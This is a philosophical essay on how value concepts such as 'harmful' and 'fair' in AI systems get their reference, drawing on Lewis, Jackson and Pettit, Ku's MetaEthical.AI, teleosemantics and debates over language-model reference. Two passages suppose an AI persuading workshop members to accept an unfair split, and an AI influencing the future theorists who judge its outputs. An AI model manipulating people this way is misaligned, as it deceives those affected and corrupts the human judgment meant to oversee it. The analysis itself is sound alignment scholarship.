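A descriptivist could try to settle whether the signal is about harm or about the staff's opinion by asking which of the two fits the description the system associates with the signal. That description is hard to specify. Any short phrase for "harmful" will leave out cases. A cluster of properties does better, but it would surely include being wrong to inflict and being a reason to complain. Those are moral concepts too, and explaining them would eventually lead back to harm.

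### Defining several words at once

David Lewis worked out a way to deal with such circles in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). His subject was the new words that a scientific theory introduces, which he calls T-terms. Every word that people understood before the theory came along is an O-term, whether or not it describes anything they can observe. To define the T-terms, write the theory as one long sentence, replace each T-term with a variable, and put "there are things such that" in front:

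∃*x*₁ … ∃*x*ₙ *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)

The result is the theory's **Ramsey sentence**, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains only old words, and it is true if some set of things stands in the relations the theory describes. Lewis calls such a set a realisation of the theory. The first T-term names whatever takes the place of *x*₁, the second whatever takes the place of *x*₂, and so on.

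If the theory has exactly one realisation, its terms name the members of that realisation. If it has none, they name nothing, as with "phlogiston". Lewis makes an exception for theories that are slightly wrong, whose terms can name whatever comes closest to fitting, if it is close enough. If a theory has several realisations, he concludes that its terms name nothing, because any choice among them would be arbitrary. Adding claims to a theory makes it less likely that several things fit it but more likely that nothing does.

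### Three platitudes about fairness

Ana, Ben and Cleo run a workshop and have $120 to share. Ana worked six hours, and Ben and Cleo worked three each. Suppose all that anyone believes about fairness is this:

1. A fair division pays people the same if they worked the same hours, and pays more to anyone who worked more.
2. A division is fair just when it cheats nobody.
3. People protest against a division when they believe it cheats them, and seldom otherwise.

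The words to define are "fair" and "cheats". The second platitude would make a useless dictionary entry, since it explains each word by the other, but here it does no damage. Putting *x* for being fair and *y* for cheating gives the Ramsey sentence:

There is a property *x* and a relation *y* such that (1) any division with *x* pays the same for the same hours and more for more hours, (2) a division has *x* if and only if it bears *y* to nobody, and (3) people protest a division when they believe it bears *y* to them, and seldom otherwise.

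To find what satisfies this sentence, we can try some rules for dividing the money. For each rule, let *x* be following the rule and let *y* be paying someone less than the rule gives them. Since the total is fixed, a division follows the rule exactly when nobody gets less than the rule gives them, so clause 2 is true for every rule we try.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
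| Equal shares | $40 | $40 | $40 | fails clause 1 |
| By length of service (Ben joined first, then Ana) | $40 | $60 | $20 | fails clause 1 |
| By the square of hours worked | $80 | $20 | $20 | passes clause 1 |
| In proportion to hours worked | $60 | $30 | $30 | passes clause 1 |

Clause 3 depends on how these people behave. Suppose Ana is content with $60, and Ben and Cleo protest if they get only $20. Under the square rule, Ana would be cheated but content, while Ben and Cleo would protest without being cheated. Their behavior fits the proportional rule, so "fair" names payment in proportion to hours, although none of the platitudes mentions proportion. In a workshop where the last hours of a long shift were exhausting, people might protest if they got less than the square rule gave them, and the same three platitudes would then pick out a different property.

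However, a rule like quus also satisfies the platitudes. It divides money in proportion to hours for totals up to ten million dollars and in proportion to squared hours above that. It passes clause 1, and no protests count against it because the workshop will never have ten million dollars to share. The platitudes therefore have at least two realisations, so "fair" names nothing on Lewis's strict rule. Adding the platitude that the size of the total makes no difference would exclude this rule but not every rule of its kind. Lewis's preference for natural properties would exclude many more.

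### Moral functionalism

In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) apply Lewis's method to the whole moral vocabulary. Their starting theory is folk morality, people's ordinary beliefs about right and wrong. Its *input clauses* lead from nonmoral facts to moral ones (killing is typically wrong). Its *internal role clauses* connect moral matters with each other (what is best is always permissible). Its *output clauses* connect moral beliefs with behaviour (people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians). Each of the three workshop platitudes is a different kind of clause. On this account, to be right is to have the property that fills the "rightness" place in folk morality.

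Jackson and Pettit's main argument for moral functionalism comes from how people argue about ethical theories. Critics of utilitarianism object that it would permit punishing the innocent, that it never lets anyone do less than the best, and that nobody could live by it. These objections concern input, internal role and output clauses, in that order. Jackson and Pettit think that if utilitarians answered all of them, nothing more could be asked of the theory. Moral functionalism explains why, since utilitarianism would then satisfy the clauses that give moral words their meaning.

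Present-day folk morality contains prejudices and contradictions, so the clauses that fix reference are those of *mature* folk morality, the theory people would converge on after addressing these faults. Kripke's communal account left unclear how the staff could all have been wrong about the lonely man. On this account, they were wrong if their verdict would not survive in the mature theory. But this depends on people converging, which Jackson and Pettit describe as the optimistic response to moral disagreement. If careful people would end up with different mature theories, "harmful" might have several extensions.

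Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that Jackson's definitions assume that exactly one set of properties satisfies folk morality. If a version of folk morality is weak enough that some set of properties is sure to satisfy it, several sets may satisfy it. The ten-million-dollar rule is a small example of this problem. The objection is serious, but it is weaker against a large theory than against three platitudes, because a rival set of properties has to match every added connection.

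Moral functionalism also suggests that the company's training data is incomplete. Jackson and Pettit describe how parents teach moral words by pointing out examples, but also by showing children how to reason with the words and what behaviour a moral judgement calls for. Ten thousand labelled pieces of advice supply only input clauses. Ordinary text supplies many of the other clauses, since people who write about harm also write about blame, apology and compensation. On this view, a system trained on a lot of text is more likely to acquire the concept of harm than one trained on labels alone, even if the two agree on every label.

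### How a description in the head can pick out something outside it

In Putnam's Twin Earth, the two Oscars associate the same description with "water" but refer to different liquids, which seems to refute descriptivism. A descriptivist can reply that a description has a referent only relative to a world, and that the Oscars live in different surroundings. An **intension** is a function from each possible world to what a term refers to there. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals in the actual world, but they have different intensions because there could have been animals with one organ and not the other.

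Two-dimensional semantics, which Jackson and Chalmers have both developed, gives each term two intensions. Suppose the Oscars both associate "water" with "the clear, drinkable liquid in the lakes around here". We can think about lakes full of XYZ in two ways. If our lakes turn out to have contained XYZ all along, water is XYZ. But if our lakes contain H2O and we merely imagine them filled with XYZ instead, most people would say we are imagining lakes without water.

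| What is actually in the speaker's lakes | "Water" in a world with H2O lakes | "Water" in a world with XYZ lakes |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | H2O | H2O, if there is any |
| XYZ | XYZ, if there is any | XYZ |

The *primary intension* is the table's diagonal from top left to bottom right. It gives what the term refers to in each world if that world is the actual one. A *secondary intension* is a single row, and it gives what the term refers to in imagined worlds once the actual facts are fixed. Both Oscars have the whole table in their heads, and their surroundings determine which row applies.

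The difference matters to any system that compares possible futures. Suppose an AI manages the workshop and could persuade Ben and Cleo to be content with $20, and Ana to protest at anything less than $80. In that future, the square rule satisfies all three platitudes. If the AI's concept of fairness picks out whatever fits the platitudes in each future, as on the diagonal, then persuading people makes $20 fair. If the concept picks out whatever fits them in the workshop as it actually is, as along a row, $20 remains unfair however contented Ben and Cleo become. Lewis's 1970 definition works like the diagonal, since in each possible world a term names whatever realises the theory in that world. Two systems that learned the same platitudes could therefore differ on whether manipulation can make $20 fair.

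### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku, a philosopher and programmer, has tried to turn this kind of theory into a definition precise enough for a computer. Ku introduced the project, MetaEthical.AI, in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019). Given unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it, the program is supposed to derive what those people value, and then a goal for an AI.

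It first looks for a *decision algorithm* that describes the brain in terms such as degrees of belief and preferences. As Ku explains in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, the algorithm needs an implementation function that translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Call this function *f*, let *B* be the step by which the brain's physical causes take it from one state to the next, and let *D* be the algorithm's own step. For a brain state *b*, leaving inputs aside, the translation has to satisfy roughly

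*f*(*B*(*b*)) = *D*(*f*(*b*))

Letting the brain run and then translating its state must give the same result as translating its state first and then running the algorithm. For example, if a state translates as believing it is raining and wanting to stay dry, the next state should translate as a decision to take an umbrella.

Many algorithms could pass this test, so the program favors one that compresses the brain's causal workings well, has coherent probabilities, pursues its preferences sensibly and explains as much of the brain as possible. These criteria are added assumptions about people, of the kind Stuart Armstrong called for.

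So far the program has found the structure of the person's thoughts, but not what they are about. Lewis could take the meanings of his O-terms for granted, but a theory of what thoughts are about needs some thoughts whose content doesn't depend on other thoughts. Ku starts from sense data, such as a patch of red in the visual field, which refer to their own occurrence. Everything else is a logical or causal combination of these. For example, a person can think of a cup as the common cause of a certain sight and a certain feeling in the hand. This description refers to an object outside the head using only what is available inside it.

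One such description is rarely enough to pick out the cup, since the factory that made the cup is also a cause of both sensations. A person's thought about the cup has to include much more, for example that it moves when the hand moves and that covering it hides it from view. As with the platitudes about fairness, many connections together fix what the thought refers to.

The program then works out what each person would value if they made better decisions by their own standards, including their standards for what to value, without unrelated distortions such as noise and bias. To compare people's values, it translates them into the things in the world that they refer to, and it then combines them into a single goal. Ku's first version takes the world's ontology, its basic kinds of thing, as given, but if the ontology changes, nothing may satisfy the old descriptions.

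Nobody could run this program. Ku believes that only one part is strictly uncomputable and that an approximation could replace it, but describes the complexity of the rest as perhaps "super-duper exponentially exponential". The program is useful because it shows how much a descriptivist has to specify. A mistake in the specification would carry through to the AI's goal. Hambly and Yeo (2025), in *Against metasemantics-first moral epistemology*, oppose using theories of moral reference to justify conclusions about what is right. A forum post, *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, warns against building highly consequential systems that depend on one person's theory. Ku accepts that the approach may be brittle and would like the AI to be able to correct its initial theory.

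### Thermostats, wireheads and Laplace's demon

Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, objected in an online discussion with Ku that the content of a desire depends on the brain's surroundings. A simple thermostat has a metal spring that opens or closes a switch. Nobody can tell what the thermostat's goal is without knowing whether the switch leads to a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a new superintelligence might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states if the first human it came across was *wireheaded*, with a device stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly. If it had first come across humans with basically the same brains in the environment they evolved in, it might have concluded that they value nutritious food and healthy babies.

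Ku replied that the simplest systems with any content refer only to their own sensory states, whatever causes those states. A system refers to outside things when its reasoning is better explained by attributing to it a thought about "the cause of this and that sensory state" than a thought about the sensory state alone. On this approach, which Ku calls neo-descriptivist, an intension doesn't depend on the outside world, so it can explain behaviour by what happens inside the brain. Two similar brains in different surroundings can therefore share an intension such as "whatever keeps my children well". A wireheaded person has pleasant sensations, but that does not show that pleasant sensations are what the person wants.

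The reply handles the wireheaded human fairly well but the thermostat less well. Chalmers's thermostat made an error when a lamp heated it, because it was about the temperature of the room. If it is about only the state of its own sensor, the lamp causes no error. Likewise, if the screening system is a simple classifier that maps text to labels, its concept would be about features of the text, and the label "harmless" could not be a mistake about the lonely man.

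Steiner answered that he was more of a descriptivist than Ku had supposed, but was making a different point. Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle, could predict a person's behaviour from physics alone, without attributing any beliefs or desires. Steiner asked for whom one attribution would be a better explanation than another. He would want to tell the demon to model him by his own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire.

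Ku's program partly answers Steiner's question, because it already contains a complete physical model and has criteria for choosing a higher-level description. Ku also holds that physical states really are beliefs and desires when they play the right roles, so the demon would be overlooking something real. But a programmer has to decide how heavily to weigh compression against coherence, and a different balance might assign a person different values. Steiner's question therefore remains open when two interpretations score about equally well, but it matters much less when one is far ahead, since any reasonable balance would give the same answer.

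### Ignorance and error

Kripke's case of Gödel and Schmidt counts against descriptivism because speakers can refer to something they know little about or have false beliefs about. But moral functionalists can allow for a good deal of error. Elliott and Isserow explain in *Moral Kombat* that a moral term picks out the "best deserver" of its role, which need not fit the role perfectly. Folk physics treats weight and mass as one property, and folk morality may likewise give one property two roles that belong to two different properties. It may also class as obligatory some acts that are merely permissible, or even wrong.

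This tolerance does not extend to the Schmidt case, because there the description fits somebody else better. If a system's beliefs about fairness fit obedience to managers more closely than they fit fairness, a descriptivist has to conclude that the system is right about obedience, while an externalist could say that it is badly wrong about fairness. The externalist's verdict seems more plausible for a person brought up among people who talk about fairness, but it is much less obvious for a system with no such history.

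Jackson and Pettit deny that deferring to experts on a term is enough to share their meaning. Someone who hears that John Doe lost on a TKO (a technical knockout in boxing), and has only a rough idea what a TKO is, can accept that Doe lost on whatever boxing experts mean by the term. If that person already meant the same thing as the experts, Jackson and Pettit argue, there would be no point in asking what a TKO is. They also argue that people can mean the same thing by a term without intending to. In their example, a mathematical genius in a poor village wrongly believes that mathematicians count 1 as a prime number. He decides to leave 1 out, so he uses "prime number" exactly as mathematicians do while intending not to.

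An engineer might try to work around a system's ignorance by having it use "harmful" for whatever the staff mean by the word. That could work, but the instruction is easy to confuse with using the word for whatever the staff would *call* harmful. If the staff use "harmful" to mean harmful but wrongly judge the lonely man's case harmless, his case counts as harmful only under the first instruction. A system following that instruction still needs some way to find out what the staff mean, and Jackson and Pettit argue that deferring to experts does not by itself supply that knowledge.

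### What would count as a description in a network?

The pattern of connections among a network's internal states is a better candidate for the description than the platitudes about fairness that many language models can write on request. Those platitudes may not govern the model's own concept. In the addition tests, Qwen3-32B often wrote down one procedure and got its answer in some other way. For unfairness, the pattern consists of what activates the state for it, which other states that state activates, and how it affects the output. If the state for unfairness regularly activated states for complaint and compensation, and these affected what the model did, the network would have something like the clauses of folk morality without having to store them as sentences.

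In *Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape*, Hänni, on behalf of a team that included Ku, proposes using a description to find a concept in a network. Researchers write down the relations that the concept should satisfy, then search for a feature that satisfies them. His main example is a 2022 experiment in which Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt looked for a signal of truth without labelling any statements as true or false. They required the scores of a statement and its negation to add up to 1, with one of the two scores close to 1. The feature they found matched the actual truth of the statements fairly well.

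That is encouraging, since two relations are a very short description. But more than one feature can satisfy them. The paired statements ended in "Yes" and "No", so a feature that only registered the last word satisfied both relations perfectly. The researchers had to subtract the average effect of each ending before they searched. Hänni notes a similar problem with searching for a model's utilities, because the expected value of any quantity satisfies the proposed relations. He suggests limiting the search to features that the network has learned because they are useful, which would exclude many contrived candidates but not a feature that registers whether a statement ends in "Yes".

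A successful search shows only that a feature fits the *researchers'* description of truth, but a descriptivist needs to know what description the network's own connections provide. To find this out, one would have to change the feature and see whether the connected states change as they should.

The description's content matters as much as whether there is one. The screening system might have acquired a description of **surface features**, such as "mentions doses, chemicals or sending money to strangers". Its concept would then cover only advice that resembles the examples, which excludes the lonely man's case. Or it might have acquired a description of an **underlying role**, such as "whatever makes people's lives go worse and gives them reason to complain". The examples helped it learn this role, which can also apply to cases that look nothing like them. Elliott and Isserow make the same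 distinction for moral words when they warn against supposing that "obligatory" refers to the list of acts that folk morality classes as obligatory. The word's role involves much more than which acts get the label.

A description of a role can still pick out the wrong thing. Both the harm and the staff's belief in it fit "whatever led the staff to choose this label", because the harm caused the belief and the belief led to the label. To exclude the belief, the description needs conditions that the belief doesn't meet. For example, the lonely man's isolation would harm him even if no staff member believed it did, and his sister could notice the harm without seeing any labels.

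## What do value concepts pick out if causes and history fix their reference?

An externalist would look to the history of the system's concept to determine whether it refers to harm or to what the staff believe is harmful, since reference can depend on facts that the system's own description leaves out. That history includes the people who taught the staff the word "harmful", the labels the staff wrote, and the network's training. But both harm and the staff's beliefs about it are part of this history, so an externalist has to say which parts fix reference.

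### Chains of use and deference to others

According to Kripke, general terms pass from speaker to speaker as names do. The first speaker applies the word to a few samples and means it to cover everything of the same kind. Each later speaker must intend to use the word with the same reference as the person they got it from. For example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

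The word "harm" was not introduced in a naming ceremony, but Mandelkern and Linzen accept that such ceremonies are an idealisation and that a word's origins can be diffuse. The chain for "harmful" would run from earlier English speakers to the staff, then through the staff's labels to the network. The last link is the doubtful one, because the staff intended to keep using the word as their parents had, whereas the network may have received each label as a 1 or a 0 and did not obviously intend anything.

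Deference to experts can also fix what a word refers to. Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches, but his word "elm" referred to elms because he relied on people who could. A member of staff who doesn't know whether a dose of heart medicine is dangerous can likewise ask a pharmacist. If the system's concept gets its reference through staff who defer to pharmacists, it can cover cases that the staff would misjudge.

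Deference has to end with people who are not merely deferring because, as Ostertag points out in *Language Models and Externalism*, a whole community can't defer to itself. Botanists naturally fill that role for elms, and toxicologists for poisons. No profession has the same authority to judge whether a friendly chatbot has crowded out a man's family, and his sister may be a better judge of that than any psychologist. Deference therefore explains how someone who knows little about harm can still have the concept, but it doesn't explain what fixes the reference for the people others defer to.

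### What selection favoured

A third mechanism needs neither intentions nor experts. Teleosemantics explains what a state is about by its function, in the sense that a heart's function is to pump blood. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate it with cats. A cat that can represent birds catches more food than one that can't, so it has more kittens, and they tend to inherit the ability. The state in the cat's brain exists because the same state in its ancestors correlated with birds. It is therefore about birds, and when a blowing leaf triggers it, the cat has made a mistake.

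Training a network resembles this process in some ways:

1. The training procedure makes a small change to the strengths of the network's connections.
2. The change makes some internal state active more often for advice with the label "harmful", and the outputs match the labels better.
3. The procedure keeps changes that improve the match, and they accumulate.
4. The state now exists because its earlier versions went with some feature of the advice. On a teleosemantic theory, the state is about that feature.

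This gives a clear account of error, which the dispositional theories struggled to provide. A state can have a function that it often fails to perform, as a diseased heart does. But the account has an odd consequence. Donald Davidson imagined a Swampman, an exact duplicate of himself that comes into existence by accident. On this account, Swampman's states have no functions and are about nothing, because he has no history of selection, even though he behaves just as Davidson would. Likewise, if two networks had identical connections and one of them had arisen by chance, only the other could have a concept of harm, and nobody could tell which one that was by examining them.

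### Do a language model's words refer?

A company today would probably build its screening system on a language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text before it is trained on any labeled examples. People wrote most of that text, and they used "harmful" in the ordinary way. If the model's words inherit their reference from the text, its word "harmful" may refer to harm before the staff label anything.

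Mandelkern and Linzen argue for this possibility by comparing two cases. Some ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke texts a friend the same sentence, which he found in a very short article, the only thing he has ever read about Peano. The ants' trail isn't about anyone, but Luke has said something false about Peano, because his use of the name goes back to Peano through other people's uses. Luke received only a string of symbols, but the string had a history, and a model that learned from the same article received a string with the same history. This is a reply to the common objection that language models' words can't refer because the models receive only strings, and strings alone don't determine what they are about.

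Luke presumably intended, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can have even such a slight intention. Koch argues in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* that a model doesn't need one. Once someone has acquired a name, she needs no special intention each time she uses it, as long as she doesn't intend to use it differently. But when she acquires it, something has to ensure that her use will continue the earlier use. An intention does this in people, and Koch argues that training does it in a language model, because a network that learns to predict the next word of human texts comes to use words as those texts do.

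This seems a reasonable reading of why Kripke asked for an intention, which was to rule out cases like the aardvark. Koch concedes that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, and with value words this could happen in practice. After a model has learned from text, companies train it further on their own labels and ratings. If the lawyers with their office slang supplied those labels, the training might give "harmful" a new use, and the word could then refer to legal exposure. Koch's argument is therefore more convincing for a model that has learned only from text than for one with this further training.

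Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that the causal chain that fixes a name's reference reaches the model at all, because training uses texts only as data about which words follow which. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the count would be the same if the books meant nothing. The comparison is not quite fair, because a count of "and" discards nearly everything about how people use the word, while a good predictor has to retain much of it. Wheeler himself holds that the model ends up with an implicit semantics and a conception of the world. He also relies partly on ChatGPT's account of how it works, which he admits does not come from introspection.

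Wheeler still thinks that the model's sentences can be true or false, because of what its designers intended. A thermostat that reads 70.3 degrees can display a truth without having any intentions, because its makers designed it to show the temperature. When a bank's computer sends a message to "Samuel", the name refers to one particular customer even if no employee has him in mind. On this view, the output "harmless" is a mistake about the lonely man because the company built the system to detect harm. But the system must also work broadly as its designers intended. It is hard to believe that a coin-flipping machine would have a concept of harm just because its designers sincerely intended it to detect harm.

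Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject all these routes. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Most people would judge that she has said something false, even though her sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat, so her intention must have settled what the word meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the point applies to all words, because any string of letters could have meant indefinitely many things. The intention need not be conscious, as long as the speaker's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

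Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models lack even intentions of this kind. They say a model breaks text into fragments that often don't correspond to meaningful units, gives "bat" the same numerical code whichever sense the writer meant, and learns only to predict fragments. The claim about the code is true of the model's input but not of its later processing. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT, an early language model whose internal representations of an ambiguous word fell into separate clusters by sense. A state in the animal cluster could explain why a model writes "bat" in much the way that Sita's concept explains why she says it. The state would still need to be about animals, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't assume that it isn't.

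They also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would learn exactly the same connections, which suggests that meaning makes no difference to what a model learns. An externalist can accept this, because the two Oscars were also exact duplicates, and "water" still referred to a different liquid when each of them used it.

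If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, a model's sentences have only the meaning we give them when we treat them as though a competent speaker had produced them. That would leave open what the model's internal states are about. If Koch is right, the word "harmful" in a model's output refers to harm, but the internal state that controls which advice the model blocks may have a different origin. Inheritance gives the word its reference, so it helps explain what the value concept refers to only if the word and the concept are connected inside the network.

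### From names to "harmful"

Most of these arguments use names like "Peano" or terms for natural kinds like "water", and "harmful" is neither. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that externalist reasoning covers only a "narrow class of expressions". Every word has a history of use, but they think the histories of "democracy" and "love" lead back to concepts in people's minds rather than things in the world.

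Baggio and Murphy make a similar point about adjectives. In their example, John and James are chasing each other, John athletically but unskilfully and James skilfully but unathletically. No single event could be both skilful and unskilful, so they conclude that these descriptions have more to do with human cognition than with the outside world. But we could equally say that there are two chases, or that skill belongs to each runner separately. "Harmful" is relative in the same way, since advice to double a dose may injure one patient and help another. This suggests that "harmful" stands for a relation between advice and a person, and relations can be part of the world just as liquids can.

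Koch's argument covers more terms than theirs does. He borrows from Christian Nimtz the idea of a **paradigm term**, which applies to whatever stands in a certain relation to actual samples. "Water" is one example on Putnam's account, and so are terms for social kinds, such as "money" and "point guard". The philosopher Sally Haslanger similarly holds that people can pick out a type by pointing to examples whenever the type is relatively objective, whether or not it is natural.

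"Harmful" is a plausible candidate for a word whose reference is fixed by causes and history. People teach it with clear examples and accept that they may later discover others, as they did with asbestos and lead paint. The case for "fair" is weaker, since people who agree on all the facts about the workshop might still disagree about which divisions are clear examples of fairness. Richard Boyd's theory would include both words, because it holds that moral terms refer to the properties that causally regulate their use.

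Inheritance does not depend on how a word first got its referent. If people's use of "fair" refers to something, training on their text could pass that reference on, as it does with "Peano", but if their use refers to nothing definite, a model has nothing definite to inherit. If Koch's argument works, it puts the model in the same position as the people who wrote its training text.

### How a credit score could be about risk

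A simple classifier that learns only from labels has no large body of text to inherit reference from. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar case, in which Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage and a neural network called SmartCredit classes her as high risk. She wants to know what makes its output an assessment of her creditworthiness.

SmartCredit was not present at any naming ceremony, and it had no intention to use a term as its programmers did. Cappelen and Dever reply that ceremonies and intentions may be just the human version of a more abstract pattern that machines can share, and they find that pattern in training. A programmer labels past customers "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function compares SmartCredit's outputs with the labels, and the training procedure adjusts the network to improve the score. This process, rather than a naming ceremony, anchors the outputs to the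 property of being high risk.

The details affect which property that is. Suppose a programmer, Pat, labels customers "high risk" if they defaulted on their loans, but also gives that label by mistake to three customers, A, B and C, who repaid. If the network is anchored to the property shared by all the customers labelled "high risk", its concept is of being high risk *or* being A, B or C. If it is anchored to the property Pat meant to mark, its concept is of being high risk. Pat might also run short of records and invent some customers. Invented customers never defaulted or repaid, so their labels may anchor the network to what Pat thinks is high risk.

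The scoring function can also affect what a network's output means. Suppose a network gives a probability of only 1% that a customer is high risk, and the customer is high risk. If it had said 0.1%, its penalty would have been less than 2% larger under the Brier score, which squares the error, but 50% larger under log-loss, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators. A theory of anchoring based on the Brier score might then imply that SmartCredit's output means "high risk", while one based on log-loss might imply that it means "a bitcoin speculator, or anyone else who is high risk".

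They choose between such theories by asking which one would give people the most knowledge when using the system. The answer may depend on how many speculators apply for loans, and on whether the bank refuses speculators anyway. This is a sensible way to decide how to *read* a credit score. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a similar rule for getting the most out of outputs they consider meaningless, but they see no reason to think it reveals what the outputs mean.

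The rule also has an awkward result for value concepts. If the company reads the screening system's output as a judgment about harm, it will form a false belief about the lonely man, but if it reads the output as a prediction of what the staff would say, it may gain knowledge. The rule therefore gives some support to the second reading, on which the system made no mistake, even though the company wanted to know whether the system had made one.

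### Why water and not oxygen?

Ostertag has a different objection to Mandelkern and Linzen, who explain why "water" refers to H2O on Earth by the presence of H2O in the word's history. Ostertag observes that such an explanation has to cite something that distinguishes what happened from some alternative. The presence of H2O explains why the word refers to H2O and not to XYZ, since there was no XYZ on Earth, but it doesn't explain why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen, because whenever people were in contact with water they were also in contact with oxygen.

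He considers whether deference to chemists could rule out oxygen as the referent of "water", since chemists don't call pure oxygen "water". But chemists also say "water" when they want a drink, and the purity they require varies between experiments. Speakers would have to defer only to the right uses by chemists, and history alone doesn't determine which those are.

This is a version of the **qua problem**. Any sample belongs to many kinds at once, so something has to determine which one people are naming. If someone points to a glass of water and names what is in it, the name could refer to water, liquids, drinks or oxygen. Similarly, the staff's harmful examples are all instances of harm, but also of harmful*, bad advice, English prose and things the staff disapprove of, and all these kinds were present throughout the labelling.

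The usual remedy is to let the speaker's thoughts help fix the reference. Putnam's speaker means "the same *liquid* as this", which excludes oxygen gas. The staff might similarly mean "whatever has the same kind of effect on people's lives as these examples". This excludes English prose and probably harmful*, since the effect on someone's life is the same whether it took one message or thirty. But it brings a description back into the theory, which makes the theory a mixture of externalism and descriptivism.

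The problem is more serious for some systems than for others, because it concerns how a word first gets its referent, and a speaker who borrows a word can leave that to other people. Luke doesn't have to settle whether "Peano" names a man or a stage in a man's life. A language model that inherits "harmful" would be in Luke's position. SmartCredit and a screening system that learns only from labels would not, because their concepts begin with the samples. What the staff think about effects on people's lives could help only if anchoring depends on what the labeler means by the labels. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if the model can have the right intentions, or if deference isn't essential to reference, but he doubts that either condition holds.

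### The frog and the fly

Teleosemantics has a similar difficulty, which philosophers usually illustrate with a frog. A frog snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs evolved, most of these were flies, and frogs that caught them had more offspring. But a frog will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. The frog has made a mistake if the state in its brain is about flies, but not if the state is about small, dark, moving things, or about flies *or* pellets. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". These candidates for what the state is about nearly always occurred together in the frog's past, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured a state for tracking one and not the others.

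Teleosemanticists disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan looks at how the frog uses the state. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it brought them food, so on her view the state is about food. Karen Neander looks at what the state responds to, so on her view it is about small, dark, moving things. Both approaches also apply to the screening system, as does Wheeler's appeal to designers, which has no counterpart in frogs.

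| What fixes the content | Frog | Screening system | Is "harmless" a mistake about the lonely man? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the state off | small, dark, moving things | wording typical of the harmful examples | no |
| What made the response pay | food | the label "harmful" | only if the staff would have labelled his case harmful |
| What the designers wanted | none | harm | yes |

Cappelen and Dever give an example of the first row. A network that sorts photographs of stop signs must be responding to some very complicated property of the images, which they call *S*. A few strips of coloured tape on a sign can remove *S* without confusing human drivers. People call the result a misclassification, but Cappelen and Dever point out that this assumes the network was detecting stop signs rather than *S*.

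Millikan's approach gives a less reassuring result for the system than for the frog. Snapping benefited frogs only when it caught food, since lookalikes such as lead pellets never fed a frog. In training, the system's score depended on the label. The output "harmful" would have earned the same score for harmless advice that staff had labelled "harmful", and it would have lost points for harmful advice they had labelled "harmless". So if content depends on what made the response successful, training selected for tracking what raters mark as harm.

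That argument considers only how training adjusts the network. The company also selects among systems when it chooses which to keep. It collected the labels because they usually accompany harm, and it might scrap a system whose users kept ending up in hospital, so preventing harm affects which systems survive this longer process. Similarly, a frog's state doesn't have to be about a full stomach just because a full stomach is a nearer cause of the frog's survival than the fly is. Teleosemantics has no agreed rule for how far back along the chain of causes to go, and here that choice determines whether the system's concept is of harm or of the raters' opinion.

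Still, the company can change the history. Pat's records of actual defaults connect the labels to what customers did, whereas the invented cases connect them only to Pat's opinion. If the staff took their labels from hospital records or interviews with users' families, harm would more often determine the score when the staff's impressions were wrong. Records also contain mistakes, so a capable learner could still learn to track what gets recorded instead of harm. But where harm and the staff's opinion differ, the labels would now tend to match harm, and an externalist can treat that as a reason to say the concept is about harm.

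### Leaving part of the work to future theorists

When past samples and past selection leave several possible referents for a concept, later events might help determine which is the right one. Koch mentions philosophers who hold that what a word refers to now can depend partly on what happens later. Iikawa and Sasaki propose a hybrid theory in which future theorists help fix reference.

This kind of view gives a natural answer to the question about oxygen. People in 1750 had samples of water and a rough idea that they were naming a liquid, and later chemists worked out which way of grouping liquids was worth having. Similarly, the labels and the staff's rough idea of effects on people's lives would narrow what "harm" could refer to, and people who later understood loneliness and dependence better would narrow it further. The output "harmless" could then be a mistake today even if nobody alive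 could show it. The view resembles Jackson and Pettit's appeal to a mature folk morality, except that actual samples and causes also limit what later theorists can choose.

Its main difficulty is the role it gives the theorists. If they only *discover* which candidate the samples had in common all along, they do not help fix the reference. If they *decide*, it is hard to see how they could decide wrongly, and two groups might decide differently. Cappelen and Dever accept decisions in some cases. They think many questions about what AI systems refer to have no answer yet, and that people may settle them by how they come to treat such systems, perhaps over a century. This is particularly risky for value concepts, because an AI that talked to the future theorists every day could influence what they decided, and so help determine whether its own past outputs had been mistakes.

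## Do moral words refer in the way that "water" does?

If causes and history fix what "harmful" refers to, something in the world has to be to "harmful" what H2O is to "water". Richard Boyd, one of the Cornell realists, made the best-known proposal of this kind about moral words in 1988. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (Brogaard and Slote, 2022), which criticises Cornell realism, describes it as the view that moral judgements are objectively true or false, and that moral properties are natural properties, which people can investigate much as they investigate kinetic energy or pain.

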